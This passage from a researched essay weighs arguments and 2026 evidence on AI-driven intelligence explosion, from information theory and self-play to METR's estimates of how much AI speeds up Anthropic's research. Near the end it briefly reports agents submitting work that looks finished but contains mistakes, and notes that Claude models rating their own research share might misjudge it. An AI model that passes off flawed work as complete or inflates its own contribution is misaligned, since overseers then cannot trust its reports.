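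Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the ability to use them together. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the second limit by letting engineers test many changes at once, and so would software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

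What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

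This makes forecasts of timing much less secure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. In Trammell's model, the same return is compatible with all three outcomes. A return below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. Forecasting a date would also require an estimate of how quickly parallelisation technology improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

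AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. They could also work on parallelisation technology. But many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not let those steps run at the same time. Coordinating a million researchers so that they learn from each other without repeating each other's work is also a research problem.

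Copies of one model also lack variety, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept less able people, whereas every copy of its best researcher is equally good. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

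Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the more important limit, so he largely accepts premise 1 as a claim about the past. He doubts that it would still hold for an enormous AI workforce, but he expects automated research to produce an explosion anyway.

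### Why more intelligence might achieve less and less

Other critics doubt that extra thinking would bring proportionate progress even if nothing else were scarce. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They expected it to slow the study of human thought in particular.

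Copying an AI would ease part of this burden, since it would have to learn a subject only once, and even Thorstad agrees that machines are good at handling large amounts of knowledge. The remaining discoveries would be no simpler, however. But developers of neural networks have made rapid progress without a theory of human thought, so difficulty in understanding the mind may not slow efforts to build one.

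Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Allen and adds arguments of his own. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable. He gives six reasons:

- **Speed is not intelligence.** Walsh adapts Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog. This is a good reply to people who rely on faster chips alone, but it does not apply to machines that already do research as well as people.
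- **Human intelligence is not a special point.** Walsh sees no reason why passing it should set off rapid growth. The best answer is that people now do the research, so a machine able to do their job would add to the labour supply.
- **Doing a task differs from learning to do it better.** Neural networks that recognised speech did not improve the method used to train them. That was true in 2016, but AI has since begun to contribute. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent.
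- **Returns diminish.** Like Chalmers, Walsh describes gains that halve each time, so that intelligence levels off. Ord's equation already includes diminishing returns, however, and growth still accelerates if λ is greater than β.
- **Intelligence may have limits.** Walsh grants that human intelligence need not be close to them, and a distant limit would end an explosion without preventing it.
- **Some problems are too hard for any computer.** This is true, but researchers can often manage with approximate answers.

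In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) addresses the same six arguments and considers a singularity more likely than Walsh does. Walsh's point about learning is the most relevant to the precondition argument because it challenges premise 5, that AI could supply the labour. His other arguments mostly concern how much that labour would achieve.

In a 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to illustrate diminishing returns. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. Felten suggests that designing machines may be similar. If the rate of improvement depended on the logarithm of intelligence, a machine that went from 10 units of intelligence to 100 would improve only twice as fast. Its intelligence would then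 grow barely faster than linearly, without an intelligence explosion.

The difficulty, which Ord raised, is that these ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by nearly 1.8, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. The precondition argument concerns how much research a machine gets done, which chess ratings do not measure.

Felten's wider point, which does not depend on chess, is that computing power has improved roughly ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times healthier or happier. Each doubling helps researchers find drugs or assess treatments, but health improves slowly. This is a serious objection to anyone who infers from rapid progress in AI that everything else will progress equally fast. It is less of a problem for those who expect AI to do the research itself, since faster computers did not replace the researchers.

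### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad brings many of these doubts together. He argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, so he does not dispute premise 5. He objects to the speed of growth and, above all, to the assumption that it will last.

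Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how strong the assumption can be. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He compares this with a 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population had been growing faster and faster, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

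Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. An extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in several fields. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop it. Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that contribute to it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

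Defenders have answers to all five, though some are better than others. On the first, they point out that economic growth sped up over much of human history, so acceleration is less extraordinary than it may seem. On the second, they argue that AI labour could grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad replies that the problems are harder no matter who works on them. He is right, but this shows only that β is greater than zero, not that it exceeds λ.

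The argument from bottlenecks is better, because the speed-up formula applies whatever the values of λ and β. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which a tenth of the components cannot be sped up, but he does not show that AI research contains a bottleneck of that size. Physical limits mean that growth must stop somewhere, but it could go well beyond human ability first.

On the fifth point, Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, has since reported that the task length on which Tadepalli based his capability estimate has doubled every four to seven months. Exponential growth in inputs has thus produced exponential growth in at least one useful output, though task length is not a measure of general intelligence either.

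Thorstad's most persuasive argument is against Chalmers's defense of the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. Chalmers compared Turing with an average person and suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability had made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this single example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns will hold up through many rounds of self-improvement.

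He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate his claim in terms of design ability alone, but it is not obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small. After these criticisms, Chalmers's example gives the proportionality thesis very little support. The newer estimates of returns to AI research are better evidence, but they too cover only a small part of the curve.

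### A weaker version of the hypothesis

Tom Davidson and a co-author have answered Thorstad and other recent critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and faces less convincing objections, yet would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

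The distinction matters because Thorstad's arguments are mostly about growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. If AI made research ten times faster for five years and then progress levelled off, society would still have to absorb 50 years of progress in five, even though nobody had built a machine as far above humans as humans are above mice and growth had never approached infinity. This scenario requires neither the proportionality thesis nor a return that stays above 1 forever.

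A modest acceleration would still face the limits on experiments and manufacture, which apply from the first day, however long growth lasts. If thinking made up only half of medical research, for example, AI could at most double its pace, even during those five years.

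## Can a system come to know what its makers did not?

Most people who worry about bottlenecks accept that an AI could discover things its makers did not know. Defenders of the bootstrapping objection deny this, and some of them rely on information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

### The data-processing inequality

Let W be some fact about the world, X a set of data about it, and Y whatever a computer produces from X. The data-processing inequality is

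I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W), the mutual information, measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about W on average. In words, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about the world. If two number plates would have produced the same blurred photograph, no software can determine from it which plate the car had.

In the Mind Matters article *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, the engineer Eric Holloway uses the data processing inequality to argue against self-improving AI. He reasons that AI is a form of processing, so it can only reduce the information in its dataset and needs more data to improve. He adds that chips will soon stop improving, and concludes that unlimited self-improvement is impossible.

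The inequality is a theorem, but it compares an AI with its data, not with its makers. Developers have read only a tiny part of the text they use for training. A model that learned everything a billion web pages reveal about chemistry would know far more chemistry than the people who built it, and the inequality would still hold.

It also applies only if Y depends on the world through X alone. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a process "information-closed". Many ways of training AI are not closed, because a proof checker, a game or some other outside source keeps supplying new information. Holloway agrees that more data would help, so his argument concerns an AI that learns nothing new from outside.

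Even for a closed system, "information" has an unusual meaning here. The trillionth digit of π follows from the definition of π, so in the theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, there is no uncertainty about it, and anyone who works it out gains zero bits. The same is true of every theorem that follows from accepted axioms, and of the best first move in chess. If the inequality kept machines from discovering such things, it would keep mathematicians from discovering them too.

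### Conservation of information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, make a related argument about programs that search for solutions. Like Chollet, they start from the "no free lunch" theorem. Since no method beats blind search on average, they argue, a program can do well on a hard problem only if somebody has given it information about that problem. They call this active information and measure it in bits:

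I₊ = log₂(q / p)

Here p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the actual search does. Their example is a five-digit combination lock that allows eight tries. A blind search has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so their chance is 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times higher, so the knowledge is worth five bits.

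Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, prove that a blind searcher cannot avoid this cost by first searching for a good search method. The difficulty of finding a method rises exponentially with the active information it has to provide.

William Dembski wrote the second paper at the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. He and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, have also argued that Darwinian evolution cannot create biological information. The institute's Walter Bradley Center supports Mind Matters, which published Holloway's article. The algebra is elementary, and this background does not count against it. But the algebra does not show where active information comes from, so the background matters when Dembski and Marks attribute that information to the programmer.

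The information can also come from sources other than the programmer. In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), a reply to a later paper in the same series, the biologist Joe Felsenstein and his co-author, Tom English, argue that ordinary physics can make similar organisms similarly fit, so organisms can become fitter in small steps without anyone having arranged for it. Dembski and Marks themselves count repeated guessing as a source, and the bits it provides come from computing, not from anything the programmer knew. The returns diminish quickly, since a thousand or so random tries provide about ten bits, only one more than five hundred would.

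Even when the programmer does supply the information, it need not include the answer. Suppose the lock clicks whenever a wheel reaches the right digit. A robot that listens for clicks can open it in at most 50 tries instead of 100,000. Its maker supplied a great deal of active information by telling it to listen, yet the robot comes to know a combination that its maker still does not. Conservation of information therefore does not support premise 8, even if we accept everything Dembski and Marks prove.

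### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Shannon's theory works as if everyone could immediately see all the consequences of what they know, such as the combination that opens a lock or the theorems that follow from a set of axioms. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of information for observers who cannot do this. Like Turing, they reject the assumption of unlimited thinking time. Alexander's proof about designers and their products also depends on that assumption.

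They consider every program that can predict some data X within a time limit T. For each program P, they add its length to the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The best program, P*, is the one with the smallest total:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

The epiplexity of the data, S_T, is the length of the best program, and it measures how much structure the observer can learn. The time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures how much still looks random. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. A series of coin tosses has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because it has no structure to learn.

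Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, and with rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was much higher. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced rich structure for a model to learn.

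Computation can therefore give an observer usable information that was only implicit in a short rule. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from their rules. Its trained network stores megabytes of strategy, but by the older measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm take up very little space.

A model can also learn to do things that the process behind its data never had to do. A mystery writer can choose the killer first and plant clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the killer's name has to infer it from the clues. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, part of which the researchers hid from the model. The model learned to infer the hidden part from the symbols, which the program never had to do because it already had the whole table.

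Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful. When they trained models on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, epiplexity rose, and the models became better at judging who was ahead but no better at chess puzzles. The theorem that high-epiplexity data exist guarantees only a modest amount of structure, and the measured values depend on the particular neural networks trained to obtain them. The work shows that information theory does not rule out a machine learning by computation, but the work cannot be used to predict how much a given machine will learn.

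### Machines that outplayed their designers

Board games provided the first practical tests. In February 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the person who designed its program. Two years later, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took up the question in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He thought it could if the designer gave it a source of random variation and a way of selecting the variations that worked. Choosing good moves is much harder than coming up with moves, but a designer who knows only what counts as winning can build a machine that tries many ways of playing and keeps those that win most often.

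Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a working example by 1959. His checkers program could look only a few moves ahead, so it had to estimate how good the resulting positions were. Norbert Wiener explains in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that nobody can work out every reply to every move, so game-playing machines need incomplete rules of thumb, as human experts do. Samuel's program used a weighted sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move, and he supplied the features but not the right weights.

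The program found the weights by playing against a copy of itself. After each move, it compared its estimate of the current position with the estimate it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The copy kept its weights fixed until it lost, then adopted the winner's. After eight or ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than Samuel. In a reply to Wiener, he still insisted that nothing came out of the machine that people had not put in. He was right in one sense, but he had not put in the ability to beat him.

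AlphaGo Zero needed much less help. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind describe how they gave it the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Training repeats the same steps:

1. The program looks ahead from the current position 1,600 times, guided by p and v. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
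2. It plays a move chosen according to π, then does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game.
3. The rules determine the winner, z.
4. The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The adjustment reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that discourages very large weights. The first part is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is large when the network's first impression differs from the result of the search.

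The network improves without anyone supplying a good move at any stage. Its judgments are worthless at first, but even random games end, and the rules always determine the winner correctly. The network therefore learns something true about positions near the end. Searches that reach those positions become more reliable, which improves the moves slightly earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening. The network also learns to judge immediately what previously took 1,600 look-aheads, so the next search starts from better judgments.

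After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated the world's best players.

Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on games by human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. In this case, training on human games helped the network at first but then limited how well it could play.

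A critique of Dembski on TalkOrigins, a website that defends evolutionary theory, cites neural networks that learned to play checkers as a counterexample to the conservation of information. Dembski and Marks could answer that the rules of the game supply the active information. The rules do supply it, but the programmers also knew the rules and still lost to the program.

Skill that comes from self-play can have large gaps. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of their games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the opponent's strategy and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. KataGo misjudged the positions the opponent led it into because it had rarely reached them in self-play, and the rules can correct a program only about positions it reaches.

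### Learning from weaker teachers

Language models begin with human writing, which has no equivalent of the rules of Go. Turing's picture of a teacher and a pupil fits them better and raises the worry that the pupil will learn the teacher's mistakes.

Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and compared it with an identical model trained on correct ones. The share of the gap it closed is

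(pupil − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 per cent and the ceiling was 90, a pupil that scored 75 recovered half the gap.

The pupils usually beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability taught it. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to its training that rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers when the teacher's differed. Pupils typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. On chess puzzles, they gained almost nothing from the weakest teachers.

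The large model already had most of the relevant knowledge from its original training on text, so the weak labels mainly told it which task to do. The result shows that a pupil that has learned elsewhere can outperform a poor teacher, but not that it discovered anything new. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows in theory that, under certain assumptions, the pupil outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. But the teacher's quality still limits how well the pupil does, and a pupil that trains on the labels for too long starts to copy their errors.

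In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch only to imitate weak players' recorded chess games, so earlier training gave the models no advantage. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at about 1,500, but a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The gain came from how the models chose their moves. A model that imitates players gives each move a probability. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose 40 per cent of players would make the best move in some position, while 35 per cent would make one mistake and 25 per cent another. At T = 1 the model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At T = 0.1 it does so about 79 per cent of the time, and with T near zero it almost always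 does. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, in which their different mistakes cancel out.

Voting works only if the players make different mistakes and the right move is already popular. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1,500 to a lack of variety. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. A model can learn which expert to follow on each question, or it can combine facts that no single expert knew together. Scientists often combine facts this way, and a model trained on every field has more facts to combine than any scientist does. A person or a machine must still check whether the resulting conclusion is true.

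### Models that learn from their own output

Model collapse can happen when each new model learns from the previous model's output instead of from outside data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models got worse and eventually produced nonsense.

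Rare events disappear first. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance will be missing from about 37 per cent of samples of a thousand examples. A model trained on such a sample may give the event a probability of zero, and then the event will also be missing from the next model's data. Common events become more common, and each generation's errors pass to the next. This is an example of the data-processing inequality in a nearly closed loop, so the experiment is evidence that a model cannot improve by training only on its own output.

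A later paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical case, the error grows without limit if new output replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. However, avoiding collapse is a much weaker result than improving.

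*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tried to make synthetic text more instructive by rewarding a model for writing text with high epiplexity. It then trained a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the results. The reward produced better text than the alternatives, but every version of GPT-2 trained on synthetic text became worse at predicting natural text. One experiment with a small, old model does not settle the matter, but it gives some reason to doubt that structure alone is enough.

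AlphaGo Zero also trained only on its own output, and it became better than any human at Go. The difference is that the rules of Go determined who won each game. A verifier like this can be very simple, since it only has to detect success, and the system can come to know much more than its makers.

### New results with an automatic check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies this principle outside games, in an arrangement similar to the one Ashby described. People write a program that scores solutions to a problem. A language model suggests changes to the code of existing solutions, the scoring program runs and scores the changed versions, and the best become the starting point for further changes.

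The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 uses 49. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and found a better one in about a fifth. Anyone can check these results by running the scoring program. DeepMind says the system's main limitation is that it cannot work on problems that nobody knows how to score automatically.

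Mathematical proof is a harder test because it usually takes more than improving a number. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 that Bloom chose from 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each be worth publishing in a leading journal.

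The verifier is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program checks that a submission proves exactly the stated problem. The AI has no internet access, and nobody knew a solution in August, so a model trained before then could not have memorised one.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one with a counterexample and the other with a proof, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000 including failed attempts. On most of the remaining problems it failed every time, in 172 attempts.

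Solving even one problem is enough to refute the claim that a machine can never find out what its makers do not know, though two out of 68 is a low score. It is also good evidence that AI can do more than recombine the answers in its training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse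 the findings.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the collection's main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

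He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on. Epoch AI's set is much smaller, but more informative in this respect because the organisation reported every failure.

A Lean proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about. Bloom was far more impressed with ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, which he called "big news", though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted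 that none had been peer reviewed.

Credit can be hard to assign even when a proof seems sound. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version. But Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach the AI used. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied.

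If Buckmaster is right, the agents worked out an idea that people already had, and this would be a poor example of a machine going beyond human knowledge, though the machine would still have finished a proof that nobody had finished. The Erdős problems are better evidence because the circumstances are much clearer.

### When checking is slow or expensive

A good verifier lets developers use a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model produces a thousand solutions and one is correct. If the verifier accepts one bad solution in a million, anything it accepts is almost certainly right. If it accepts one bad solution in a hundred, it will pass about ten along with the correct one, and someone will have to work out which is correct. Producing more solutions does not help, because the number of bad ones accepted grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

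Even in mathematics, reliable checking can take a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to rebuild an earlier result that Lean's library lacked. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that proofs in specialised fields are hard to verify without expert review. Experts are scarce and may not be able to follow the proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes one who found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

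In the laboratory sciences, experiments are a reliable way to test ideas, but they are slow and expensive. Simulations are quicker, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that running one can reveal structure that was only implicit in a physical theory. However, a simulation can test a new idea only against the theory built into it. If that theory is wrong, a system that trains against the simulation will learn the theory's errors, and only an experiment can correct them.

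AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by suggesting better ones, much as AlphaGo Zero's network reduced the number of moves it had to consider. But the network learned which moves to consider from millions of finished games. A field that needs a clinical trial or a new particle accelerator for each test can't supply nearly as many results. AI research falls between Go and these fields, because each training run produces a score but is often expensive.

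Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to check. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not comment. If the mathematicians are right, AI has started to take over the choice of research questions. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm an answer but can't assess whether the question was worth asking, and human scientists sometimes need decades to find that out.

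## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

People who write about AI research often conflate three claims: that AI does much of the work, that research goes faster as a result, and that the speed-up is itself growing. A runaway loop requires all three. A laboratory could hand most of its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old pace, if coding had never been the bottleneck. It could also become twice as fast and then stay at that speed. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence for the first claim, fairly good evidence for the second and very little for the third.

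### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a specialist up to a few days, while a person supervises it. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, interpret the experiments and decide which ideas to pursue, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

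By mid-August the company's researchers were also running coding agents for the equivalent of 3.1 AI workdays per human workday. A coding agent is a program that writes code, uses tools and works through long series of steps. The 3.1 figure measures how much the agents run, not what they achieve. If a researcher runs four agents on the same problem for a day and all four give wrong answers, the total still rises by four AI workdays, even though the research hasn't advanced.

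Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete a research task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

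In the six months before the September announcement, agents needed a person to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Agents also hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes, which people then have to find and correct. They remain weak at planning experiments and at research judgement. So AI has taken over much of the coding and some of the analysis, but much less of the choosing and checking, which are also cognitive labour.

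Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead. It rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude models did the rating, so any tendency they have to misjudge AI's part in a project could distort the whole series. Even an accurate index would show only who did the research, so it could reach 100 per cent while progress slowed.

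Outside tests suggest that AI agents can do the work of a research project without producing good research. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis et al., agents did the engineering for two research projects, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and agents have improved since then, but a success rate on short tasks would not have revealed the problem. Demirer et al. and He et al. have found a related gap in software, where AI increases the amount of code people write more than the number of finished products they make.

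### Whether research goes faster

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, whose data on task length Tadepalli used to estimate the capability return, had staff study Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. They examined test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

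The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR estimates that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise because it takes other evidence into account. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

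Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the tests. The estimate was 1.4, rather than 1.9, when METR included models from other developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

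Much also depends on three unreleased Anthropic models, which the company finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model in early 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They may, but only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators can test them.

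Anthropic's own estimates had been somewhat lower. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

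| Estimate for Anthropic | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | below 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Technical report on the Opus 5.5 model, September | at least 1.5 |
| Technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

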